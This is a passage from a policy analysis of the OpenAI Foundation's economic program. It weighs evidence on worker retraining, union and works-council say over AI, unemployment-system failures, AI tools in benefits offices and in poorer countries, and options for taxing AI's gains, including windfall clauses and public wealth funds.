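These estimates are probably too high. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is nearly $6,000 a year, and $3,000 a quarter is $12,000, compared with about $1,000 a year in the randomized trials. This is partly because the trials average over everyone offered a place, including people who never attend. But people who sign up for a course may also be more determined than those who don't, and matching on age, education and past pay cannot correct for that difference. In the first version, only about 108,000 of 1.67 million training records had enough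 information to use.

The finding about direction is more believable than the size of the gains, because determined people move both toward AI-intensive work and away from it. Jacobs and Canedy found that the system rarely moved people into work less open to automation, which seems to conflict with this finding. However, most people in their data received no training, and they measured how routine a job is, which suits older kinds of automation. A move from warehouse work to an office job could count as progress on their measure while raising the person's exposure to AI.

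Timing may explain some of the recent gains. The first version of the study attributes the positive returns largely to years when employers were short of workers and hired people they might otherwise have ignored. But an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations, by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, found that programs appeared to do better when unemployment was high. Nobody has yet tested retraining while AI was displacing large numbers of people.

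### What might not carry over

The best programs may be preparing people for jobs that AI can do. Per Scholas trains people as help-desk technicians, who answer many routine questions, much like customer service representatives, whose jobs score high for exposure to AI. Year Up sends people into technology and financial operations. QUEST's nursing courses look safer because much of the work is physical. The gains at Per Scholas shrank in years 9 and 10, but this is poor evidence of an AI effect because most of that period came before ChatGPT's release.

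Displaced office workers also usually earned more before training than participants in the first Per Scholas trial, who had averaged $10,833 in the previous year. The second trial's treatment group averaged about $41,000 in year 8, a success compared with the control group's $35,600. But $41,000 would have been a pay cut of almost a third for a bookkeeper who had been earning $60,000 at the time.

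Such workers also give up more pay to study. Someone who could find another job at $40,000 loses about $11,500 in pay during a 15-week course and $77,000 over 23 months, far more than either program spends on them. Work Shift reports that Anthropic warned that sector programs are not designed for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to recover their old incomes. Jacobs and Canedy found that outcomes worsened with age, and older people have fewer working years to recover the cost.

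Clerical workers may be better suited to retraining than programmers. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) find that 6.1 million Americans, about 4% of the workforce they studied, work in occupations where exposure to AI is high and workers would probably struggle to adapt to losing their jobs. Most are in clerical and administrative roles. A health-care course could raise pay for many of them, but nobody has shown that a 50-year-old secretary would benefit as much as the younger, poorer people in the trials.

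Demand for a job can also collapse before a course ends. If there were a 2% chance each month that employers would stop hiring for it, the risk would be about 7% over a 15-week course and 37% over a 23-month one. Shorter courses that people can add to later reduce this risk, and so does updating the curriculum when demand changes. Per Scholas moved from computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of technology skills in the 2010s and raised earnings in both periods, but AI may require faster changes.

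Jacobs's more basic objection is that training may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. Katz and colleagues reply that sector programs target jobs employers are struggling to fill, and that people who miss out on them usually have comparable alternatives. That reply is convincing when a program trains a few hundred technicians in New York, but it would be much less so if every state trained its former office workers as nurses.

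### What to measure

Course completions would be a poor measure of the better work, stability and real choices the Foundation wants. St. Nick's Alliance, the WorkAdvance site in New York that trained people for environmental cleanup, raised the share of participants receiving education or training by 21 percentage points but had almost no effect on their earnings in the second year. Job-placement rates, on the other hand, can understate a program's benefits. Per Scholas would look useless from year 5 onward if researchers counted only who had a job.

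To measure whether people found better work, the Foundation could ask grantees to compare participants' hourly pay, yearly earnings and benefits with those of a randomly chosen control group, to see whether the program helped, and with those from their old jobs, to see whether they have recovered. It could measure stability by how many months people work over two years and how much their hours and income vary from month to month. A permanent job that lasts a year should count for more than four short contracts with the same total pay.

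Real choice is harder to measure, but researchers could record how many suitable offers people receive, whether they could afford to turn one down, and whether several employers recognize their new certificate. A trainee whose only offer is from the firm that designed the course can get a job but has little choice. The Foundation should also record how exposed the new occupation is to AI and check a few years later whether employers are still hiring for it.

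How long researchers follow participants can change whether a program appears to work. QUEST appeared to have lowered earnings after two years, and a funder who judged it then would have dropped one of the most successful programs anyone has tested. Ten-year surveys are expensive, but official earnings records cost much less to use, and researchers on the second Per Scholas trial used them to get data for 99% of participants. The Foundation could require grantees to get participants' permission at enrollment to use those records, since getting it years later would be much harder.

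## Giving workers a say and public agencies the means to help

Income support and training reach people after an employer has decided what to do with AI. Siddarth and Zaremba want workers to have a say in that decision and citizens to have a say in the institutions that shape economic change. Funding can help prepare for these changes, and for better public agencies and AI services, but employers and legislatures control much of what else is needed.

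### Ways to influence an employer's use of AI

Workers and citizens can have a say through several kinds of body, with very different powers.

| Form | Who takes part | Power over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collective agreement | A union and an employer | Whatever the two sides sign |
| Works council | Representatives whom employees elect | Information, consultation and sometimes consent |
| Board seats | Directors whom employees elect | Votes on company strategy, usually in a minority |
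| Citizens' panel | A random sample of the public | Recommendations |

A collective agreement is enforceable. If management breaks it, the union can file a formal complaint and take it to an outside arbitrator, according to CWA, a US communications union. At the news outlet Politico, reporters forced management into arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools, and the tools were dismantled, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). The Microsoft-owned game company ZeniMax must notify its union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools.

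How well a union agreement protects workers from AI depends on its wording. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, reproduced by the teachers' union AFT (2026), rules out layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI. An employer could still blame the budget, and the union would have to show that AI was the real cause. Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects a union's proposed terms, keeps AI use in the university's "sole discretion" and offers a committee where the union can raise concerns.

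In Germany, workers have some of these rights by law. Employees at any workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council. The employer must consult it when planning to use AI and needs its consent for technology that can monitor behavior or performance. The council can also bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. But in 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT without the council's consent, because they used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did.

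German companies with more than 500 employees generally give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, and those with more than 2,000 give them half, though the chair can break ties in the shareholders' favor. These boards discuss strategy but rarely choose software. Citizens' panels suit questions that go beyond one firm, such as how a state should share AI's gains. Ireland's 99-member citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, but parliament had to call a referendum before voters could approve the change in 2018.

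### The agreement at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital system with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated unusually detailed AI terms with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of them. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and describe them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. About 300 union leaders and 80 managers met in February 2025 to discuss what they expected, and a joint subgroup then spent more than 150 hours on AI.

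The two sides disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a role from the moment managers define the problem. Managers worried about confidentiality and pointed out that many parts of Kaiser make technology decisions. Suppose nurses spend two hours a day on notes. If managers ask them early, they might explain that they enter the same facts on three forms, and removing two could solve the problem. Once managers have bought a note-writing tool, nurses can do little more than ask for training.

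The subgroup agreed on its text in August 2025. A national task force of five union and five management members will hear about technology planned for several regions, discuss concerns and make recommendations. It can also discuss AI in hiring and performance reviews. Kaiser already has about 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which front-line staff and managers discuss how to improve their department. These teams will get training to find problems that technology might solve, and a shared database will let people elsewhere see their ideas.

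Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2026) gives employees a say at every stage on paper, but the task force still has to work out how to involve them early, and its listed duties do not include a veto. The parties also commit to "timely communication" about technology that affects people's roles, which is a weaker promise than a fixed number of days' notice.

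Kaiser is also an unusually favorable case because it has had a formal labor-management partnership since 1997. Even so, the wider contract talks involved two work stoppages, including a five-week strike, Maui Now reported. Union members ratified 52 local contracts by April 2026, after nearly 11 months of bargaining, according to Kaiser Permanente (2026). One of the unions, OFNHP (2026), told members that local contracts would give it stronger enforcement of pay and conditions, while Alliance-wide programs would continue in a separate addendum. If the AI terms are in that addendum, workers may find them harder to enforce than the terms on pay.

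Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but Kochan presented his own framework for worker involvement to both sides before bargaining began, so he is not a neutral judge of it. It is also too early to tell whether the agreement changes which tools Kaiser buys or how many people it employs.

### Effects on pay, jobs and technology

Worker directors, an older form of representation, have a longer record. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a German reform that removed the requirement for worker directors at stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for slightly older ones. The researchers found no difference in wages or in labor's share of income, and the firms with worker directors invested, if anything, more.

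Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers at firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Productivity and firms' chances of survival rose slightly. Effects on pay and job security were small at most, and workers were no less likely to quit.

Unions with the power to bargain over pay seem to achieve more. American union members typically earn 10–15% more than similar nonunion workers, though unions may form at firms that would have paid well anyway. To avoid that problem, John DiNardo and David Lee compared workplaces where unions narrowly won an election with those where they narrowly lost, and found little effect on wages, employment or business survival. A union that barely wins may have little leverage, so their result is weaker evidence about strong unions.

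The evidence on how worker representation affects the use of technology is mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found less digital technology at German workplaces with works councils, except where many people did physically demanding work. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini found that European workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analytics. Both studies compare workplaces that differ in other ways, and neither covers today's AI agents. But they give little support to the idea that representation simply blocks new technology, or that consultation alone will raise pay.

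### Workers without a union

Unions represented only 11.2% of American workers in 2025, according to Axios. The rate was about 36% in education, training and library jobs, but 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Many of the workers most exposed to AI therefore have no union to negotiate for them. Even strong unions meet resistance, as shown by an arbitration ruling reported in Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

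The Foundation could pay for training, public databases of contract terms, and technical advisers who help workers' representatives question a vendor's claims. It could also fund independent researchers to follow new agreements and compare workplaces that adopt them at different times. Another philanthropy, the Omidyar Network, has already supported this kind of work by helping to fund the Kaiser research.

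A grant cannot force an employer to sign an agreement with its workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* calls for laws such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to organize a union and would punish employers who break labor law. German-style works councils are difficult to copy in the United States because a 1935 statute, meant to stop companies from creating fake unions, forbids employers to dominate or support organizations that deal with them on workers' behalf. That rule could be an obstacle for a foundation that wanted to test works councils at nonunion firms.

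### The Foundation's invitation to the public

Siddarth and Zaremba hoped that people's accounts of their own jobs and communities would reveal what formal research might miss. They called the invitation an early step toward broader channels for collective input.

At the start of October 2026, none of the six recent posts on the OpenAI Foundation's home page reported what people had written or how it had affected the program. OpenAI, the company, had held a separate call for policy ideas and was then choosing recipients for its own grants. The call drew more than 400 responses and had closed by 9 June, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

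Open invitations can help uncover problems, but they are a poor way to measure how common those problems are, because the people affected may be more likely to reply. Suppose 1% of workers have lost a job to AI and 10% of them reply, compared with 1% of other workers. People who lost a job to AI would then make up about 9% of the replies, nine times their share of all workers. A single reply can still be valuable if it describes a problem that surveys don't cover, such as unpaid time spent correcting AI output.

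The Foundation could follow up with a random-sample survey to find out how common such problems are, and pay a citizens' panel to weigh possible responses. It could publish what it heard and explain which suggestions it accepted without needing a new law. The Foundation's board would decide whether to give the panel any power over grants.

### What went wrong with pandemic unemployment payments

Siddarth and Zaremba write that "the best-designed program fails if the infrastructure to run it doesn't exist." US unemployment insurance ran into this problem in 2020, when new claims rose from under 300,000 a week to around six million by the end of March. Many states processed claims on decades-old computer systems, and New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959.

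Federal standards expect states to make 87% of first unemployment payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state. By June 2020, states were making only about half on time. A family without savings could fall behind on rent while it waited for money that Congress had already approved.

Old systems also affected how much people received. Congress considered replacing each worker's full wage, but many states could not have programmed the calculation quickly, so it added a flat $600 a week. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. Someone who had made $500 a week and qualified for $250 in regular benefits received $850.

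GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that $100–135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits during the pandemic, went to fraudulent claims. It attributed part of the risk to four new emergency programs, record demand and the need to act quickly. For instance, the program for gig workers at first let applicants vouch for their own eligibility, which made it easy to file claims with stolen identities.

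The Labor Department replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates" the fraud, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). Even half of GAO's lower figure would be 200 times the Foundation's pledge. GAO reported that by May 2023 states had identified $55.8 billion in overpayments, including honest mistakes, but had recovered only $6.8 billion, including $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments.

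A grant could pay engineers to simplify one state's application form, test its system with a simulated surge of claims, and publish the software for other states to use. But a grant could not replace steady public funding. In June 2023 Congress took back hundreds of millions of dollars meant to help states prevent fraud and improve their systems, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

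### Automation and AI in benefits offices

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system to accuse people of fraud by comparing records and sending out questionnaires. The state could make them repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value. The state's first review found that 93% of about 22,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. A later review found an error rate of 44% in cases where staff had played some part. The system used fixed rules, not a language model, but people faced much the same problem of contesting a decision that nobody could explain to them.

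Even a fairly accurate fraud detector can wrongly flag many people, because most claims are honest. If 5% of a million claims are fraudulent, software that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims would flag 45,000 fraudulent claims and 47,500 honest ones. Stopping payment on every flagged claim would hurt more honest people than criminals. Having staff check each flagged claim first would protect honest claimants, provided the agency had enough staff.

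Language models may be more useful for helping caseworkers understand complicated rules. Jennah Gosciak, Eric Giannella and colleagues tested this with caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles, using hard questions about food assistance. Caseworkers without AI answered 49% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher when caseworkers saw suggestions that were 96–100% accurate, though they still ignored many correct ones. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers otherwise found easiest.

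Members of the public are even less likely to spot a mistake. In 2024, journalists at The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. That is illegal, and a worker who relied on the answer would have lost money.

Agencies can test a tool safely by running it on old cases with known answers, then letting it advise staff but not make decisions. The Foundation could fund such tests and require grantees to publish error rates for different groups of claimants. Its October partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation already supports AI in city services. Only law can guarantee claimants an explanation, a human review and continued payments during an appeal.

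### Why effects may differ in poorer countries

The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm, trade or do manual work. Fewer jobs there are at immediate risk, but fewer people can use AI to do their jobs better. The Philippines is one important exception, with well over a million people working in call centers and other outsourced services. They could lose work because of decisions by firms abroad, and local unions and governments cannot easily bargain with those firms.

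Unemployment insurance is also rare where most people work informally, without a registered employer. A program that relies on payroll records, as the American ones do, would miss these workers. Cash transfers through mobile phones may be more practical.

Language is a further obstacle. *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation) reports that leading AI models work well in only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages. In one example, a model might translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water had broken as "thrown away water". *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) reports that 60 partners, including the OpenAI Foundation, have joined an effort to reach more than three billion people over five years, though they had yet to settle how to govern the effort. Grants can pay for recordings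 and translators, but communities need enforceable rights over their data to control what companies do with it.

### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

Access to advice does not help everyone equally. Researchers recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, including car wash owners and food sellers, for a randomized trial from May to November 2023. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions through WhatsApp. Four in five participants had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

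*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no statistically detectable effect on average. But the AI adviser improved results by just over 15% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and worsened them by about 8% for those who had been struggling. If a strong business earned $100 a week and a weak one $50, they would end up earning $115 and $46, so the strong business would earn two and a half times as much as the weak one instead of twice as much.

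The groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. A price cut, for example, may help a busy shop with healthy margins and ruin one that barely covers its costs. Current models give much better advice than GPT-4 did, and a newer one might first request details of the owner's margins. But the owner would still need money and judgment to act on the advice. The Foundation could fund a new trial that also gives struggling owners a few hours with a human mentor, and judge it by those owners' results, separately from the average.

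### Forecasts for farmers

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million to AI forecasts of weather and crop disease for 100 million small farmers in Asia and East Africa over three years. The foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) credits the investment to its civil society team and does not describe it as part of the economic pledge. The cost is low, at 60 cents per farmer, because AI models need far less computing power than traditional forecasting and governments will help deliver the forecasts. One of the six recipients, AIM for Scale, received $10 million to help governments with that delivery, according to Toler's *AIM for Scale receives $10 million to bring AI-powered weather services*.

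The idea has better evidence than most AI services. Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran a randomized trial of monsoon forecasts across 250 Indian villages. Farmers planted less land if they learned that the rains would come later than they had expected, and those who received good news spent more on their crops.

Scoones (2026), in *Can AI models help farmers in the face of uncertainty?*, objects that weather will always be uncertain and that more information does not always improve predictions. But uncertain forecasts can still be useful. Suppose a farmer gains $40 by following a correct forecast and loses $30 by following a wrong one. If 70% of forecasts are correct, the average gain is $19 a season (0.7 × $40 − 0.3 × $30). But three seasons in ten go badly, and a family without savings may have to give up farming after the first bad one. Crop insurance could cover that risk, if a government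 or insurer were willing to pay.

Advice also has little value to someone who can't afford to follow it. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her damaged maize and learns from an AI app, in Kikuyu, that the pest is fall armyworm. She still has to buy the treatment after a bad year. A trial could compare the harvests of farmers given the app, cash, both or neither. If cash alone raised harvests nearly as much as cash and the app together, the Foundation would know to spend less on the app.

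## Raising revenue from AI's gains

Most of the help described so far depends on wages. Siddarth and Zaremba say these measures "are not designed for" a world in which much less income comes from wages. Many people would then have no new wage to top up, and the taxes that fund most support would come from a shrinking part of the economy. The Foundation therefore wants testable designs for taxes on capital and economic rents, payments from windfall profits, and public wealth funds.

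### What a falling labor share does to tax revenue

A falling labor share doesn't necessarily reduce tax revenue or workers' total pay. At a constant tax rate, taxes on wages bring in less only if the labor share shrinks faster than the economy grows. If national income grows by 2% a year, the labor share could fall from 50% to 41% over ten years before wage taxes raised less than at the start. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, considers a fall that steep and long highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into other jobs.

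Revenue will probably grow by less than the boom suggests. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3%, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, because capital income is taxed less than labor income. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) puts the deficit at $2.2 trillion, about ten times the extra revenue.

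*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models a boom that adds a percentage point to annual productivity growth, with all the extra income going to the richest fifth of households. If those households receive it as both wages and capital income, federal debt after 30 years is lower by 94% of GDP than it would be without the boom. If they receive it only as capital income, debt is lower by just 49% of GDP, because the model taxes that income at 15% instead of 25.9%.

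Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy in which machines do most of the work. They calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise, given that people work less as the tax rises:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. US taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of output. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes alone could not raise that much once the labor share fell below about 29%, which is far below today's level. At 29%, the government would need to tax wages at 88%.

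### What labor and capital pay now

Estimates of US tax rates on labor and capital differ partly because they measure different things. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the effective rate is around 25% for labor and 5% for equipment and software. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes that comparison and cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take an average of 17% of labor income.

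For new investments, economists often use the marginal effective tax rate:

marginal effective rate = (return before tax − return after tax) ÷ return before tax

If an investment must earn 6% before tax to leave investors with 5%, the rate is 17%. The rates for new corporate investment and land in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) and reflect the 2025 tax law. The last row is Dynan and colleagues' estimate for wealthy households.

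| Source of income | Effective tax rate |
|---|---|
| Labor, average federal rate | 17% |
| New software | 1.8% |
| New equipment | 3.3% |
| New commercial and health-care buildings | 22.1% |
| Land | 22.4% |
| Existing assets and profits above the normal return | 28% |

The tax rates on software and equipment, including AI chips, are low because companies can deduct the full cost immediately. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips and gets $110 back a year later. At a tax rate of 21%, the deduction saves it $21, so it puts in only $79 of its own money. It then pays $23.10 in tax on the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is still a 10% return. If the chips brought in $200 instead, the government would take 21% of the extra $90. The deduction therefore exempts the normal return, which is the minimum investors need, but profits above it are still taxed.

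ITEP, a left-leaning tax institute, argues that the law favors machines over workers because a company can deduct the cost of a $500,000 machine immediately but deducts $500,000 in wages over the ten years it employs someone. But as Michel argues, the company also pays those wages over ten years, so it deducts both costs when it pays them. His argument holds up less well when companies borrow to buy equipment, because they can also deduct the interest. The Congressional Research Service estimates the tax rate on debt-financed equipment at −21.2%, which is a subsidy.

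### Taxing capital, rents or spending

The simplest way to shift taxes toward capital is to raise existing rates on profits, dividends and capital gains and use the money to cut taxes on wages. Dynan and colleagues cite a proposal by Zachary Liscow to raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate, and to end a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. That rule could spare the heirs of AI founders a great deal of tax, because the founders' wealth is mostly in shares they have never sold.

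The best argument for such taxes is that they collect money where the gains are. Weinzierl (2025) adds in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that most countries already tax capital, and that doing so may help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He thinks this benefit could outweigh some lost investment.

The main objection is that a tax on the normal return discourages investment or drives it abroad. Workers with less equipment produce less, so they may bear part of the tax through lower wages. Michel also rejects the idea that capital is gaining at labor's expense, since labor's share of income after taxes and depreciation is close to its long-run average of 69%.

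Korinek and Lockwood would mostly spare the normal return but tax rents heavily, since investors would by definition have gone ahead without them. But rents are hard to tell from a reward for risk. If ten AI start-ups cost $1 billion each, nine fail and one brings in $12 billion, the investors make 20% overall. A tax that took half of the winner's $11 billion profit would leave them with $6.5 billion for the $10 billion they spent, so investors who expected such a tax would not fund the start-ups.

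A government can avoid this by sharing losses as well as profits. If it refunded half the cost of all ten start-ups and took half of what the winner brought in, investors would put in $5 billion and receive $6 billion, still a 20% return. Norway does something similar with oil companies. It taxes their profits at 78% but lets them deduct most investment immediately and refunds part of their losses. The companies keep drilling, though an oil field, unlike an AI company, can't move to another country.

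Korinek and Lockwood's first choice for raising revenue is a tax on consumption, like the value-added taxes common in Europe. It falls on wages and existing wealth when people spend them, without discouraging saving. A 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on both wages and existing wealth. Replacing all current US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

Siddarth and Zaremba's list of revenue ideas does not include consumption taxes. These taxes have a weakness in the kind of economy the Foundation fears, because a billionaire who reinvests nearly everything pays very little. For a distant future in which AI systems or their owners reinvest most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing capital itself at about 4% a year.

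Korinek and Lockwood agree with Michel that a tax on the computing power that businesses use is a poor way to raise money today. A hospital that paid such a tax would add it to its bills, and so would every supplier that used AI, so the final price would depend on how many taxed steps came before it. They would instead tax AI services when consumers buy them. The Tax Policy Center also thinks that better taxation of capital income would probably achieve more than a special AI tax. The Tax Foundation warns against designing tax policy around the most extreme forecasts.

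### Windfall payments

A windfall tax is compulsory, but a company can also promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract under which a company would owe a larger share of its profits as they grew relative to world output. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%.

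Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion in 2010 dollars.

| Band of profit | Profit in the band | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $268 billion | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above $26.8 trillion | $0 | 50% | $0 |
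| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Signing early is attractive because a company gives up little when such profits are improbable. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that the promise had an expected cost of about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning them. A company that now thinks its chances are much better would be giving up more, so it has less reason to sign.

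The clause also needs only the company's consent, not a legislative majority, and it could pay for help in countries that have no AI companies to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, and they worry that companies would find ways around the contract.

Because the clause applies higher rates to higher bands of profit, a company could lower its bill by splitting itself up. Five companies earning $1 trillion each would owe $36.6 billion between them, 93% less than one company earning $5 trillion would owe. The total would also be lower if several AI companies simply shared the market. The thresholds are also very high. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company that earned $200 billion this year would owe $800 million, or 0.4% of its profit. AI could put many people out of work long before the clause raised much money.

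OpenAI's old profit cap was a mechanism of this sort. The recapitalization removed it seven months before the Foundation offered to study windfall payments.

### Public wealth funds

The Foundation's two models, Norway's and Alaska's funds, both turned oil money into investments, but they work differently.

| | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global | Alaska Permanent Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | The state's oil and gas revenue, from taxes, its own stakes in fields and dividends from the energy company Equinor | At least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income |
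| Owner and manager | The finance ministry owns it for the people; the central bank invests it abroad | The state owns it; a state corporation invests it |
| Yearly draw | About 3% of the fund on average over time | 5% of its average value over five years |
| Size in 2025 | About $2.1 trillion at the end of the year | About $85 billion |
| Dividend | None; the money goes into the national budget | $1,000 per eligible resident in 2025; the rest of the draw pays for state services |

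A fund can pay out indefinitely if it draws no more than its investments earn after inflation. The size it needs is

fund needed = payment per person × number of people ÷ yearly draw

Paying $1,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $270 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $6.75 trillion to cover this, more than three times the size of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. At the same rate, the $250 million pledge would provide about 4 cents per adult each year. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI, worth $130 billion at the recapitalization, would provide $5.2 billion, or about $19 per adult. All of OpenAI, at its June 2026 valuation of $852 billion, would provide about $126 per adult.

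Building a $6.75 trillion fund would also take 19 years if Congress saved $216 billion every year (the full revenue gain in Iselin and Nunn's rapid-growth case) and the fund earned 5% a year after inflation. The fund could pay nothing out during that time.

Alaska and Norway also had the advantage of a claim on their oil before any company pumped it, whereas private investors already own the AI companies. To get shares, the U.S. government would have to borrow, raise taxes, or make companies hand them over. Dynan and colleagues describe borrowing as a leveraged bet. If the government borrowed $1 trillion to buy shares and their price fell by 30%, it would lose $300 billion, probably while its tax revenue was also falling.

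The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz have proposed that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. A 5% levy on companies worth a combined $10 trillion would create a $500 billion fund, enough to pay each adult $74 a year. Congress would have to decide what counts as an AI company, which is hard because banks and retailers also build AI systems.

The strongest argument for public ownership is that a government that owned shares would get back some of the money companies save through tax loopholes, since that money is left for shareholders. A later Congress can also cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away a fund of shares. Korinek and Lockwood value such funds as insurance because the funds pay most if AI makes companies vastly more profitable and little if it doesn't.

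Politicians might still use the fund to reward favored industries, or hesitate to regulate companies whose profits pay for a popular dividend. A broad fund that never votes its shares would reduce both risks, but it would capture less of the gain if a few AI companies did much better than other companies.

### Rules that adjust themselves

The Foundation also wants to study rules that tie tax rates or dividends to an indicator such as the labor share. A simple version would be

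corporate tax rate = 21% + 2 × (50% − labor share)

with 21% as the minimum. If the labor share fell to 47%, the rate would rise to 27%. If AI had little effect on the labor share, companies would pay no more than they do now.

Such a rule could fail because it takes effect too late. Suppose the labor share fell to 47% in 2028, statisticians published the annual figure in spring 2029, and the new rate began in January 2030. Companies would have paid the old rate on two years of unusually high profits. They would also have months to bring sales forward into 2029 and put off equipment purchases until 2030, when each dollar of deductions would save them 27 cents instead of 21. The law could prevent this by applying the new rate to profits from 2028 onward and collecting the extra tax later, but companies would then have to plan without knowing their tax rate.

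The national labor share can be misleading because when employees cash in certain stock options, statisticians count the gain as labor income. If workers at AI companies cashed in $160 billion of these options in one year, the labor share would rise by about half a percentage point and the tax rate would fall by one point, even though most people's pay had not changed. A single company can hardly change the national figure, but a rule based on each company's own labor share would be much easier to cheat, because a company could put its servers in one subsidiary and its staff in another.

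Politicians can override a formula, as they have in Alaska. State law sets out how to calculate the dividend, but since 2016 the governor and legislature have set the amount in each year's budget. Dynan and colleagues suggest a rule under which the government would automatically start buying stock once capital's share of income passed a set level. Congress could cancel that rule too, but it would at least have to do so openly.

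### The company's own proposals

Seven weeks before the Foundation announced its pledge, the company OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It recommended relying more on taxes on capital, such as higher taxes on "capital gains at the top", corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It also raised the idea of a tax linked to automation.

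The most radical proposal in OpenAI's paper, according to Fortune (2026), was a nationally managed public wealth fund partly funded by AI companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reported that the paper also proposed dividends for citizens and safety nets that expand automatically. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

The Foundation's list includes many of the same ideas, so its grants could test proposals from the company it controls, which would pay some of these taxes. Some of the company's own research grants, which are much smaller, also cover these ideas, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Tax Foundation, which opposes a special AI tax, is comparing ways to tax AI's gains. The European Centre for International Political Economy is studying employee ownership and social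 wealth funds, and the Windfall Trust is setting up national working groups on economic policy. Their results are due in 2027.

### Profits that cross borders

AI companies can move profits more easily than oil companies can, because their main assets are software and the rights to it. Suppose an American company makes $10 billion in profit from customers in a country with a 25% tax rate. If its local branch pays $6 billion to a subsidiary in a country with a 15% rate for the right to use the model, the tax bill falls from $2.5 billion to $1.9 billion, even though no customers, staff or data centers have moved.

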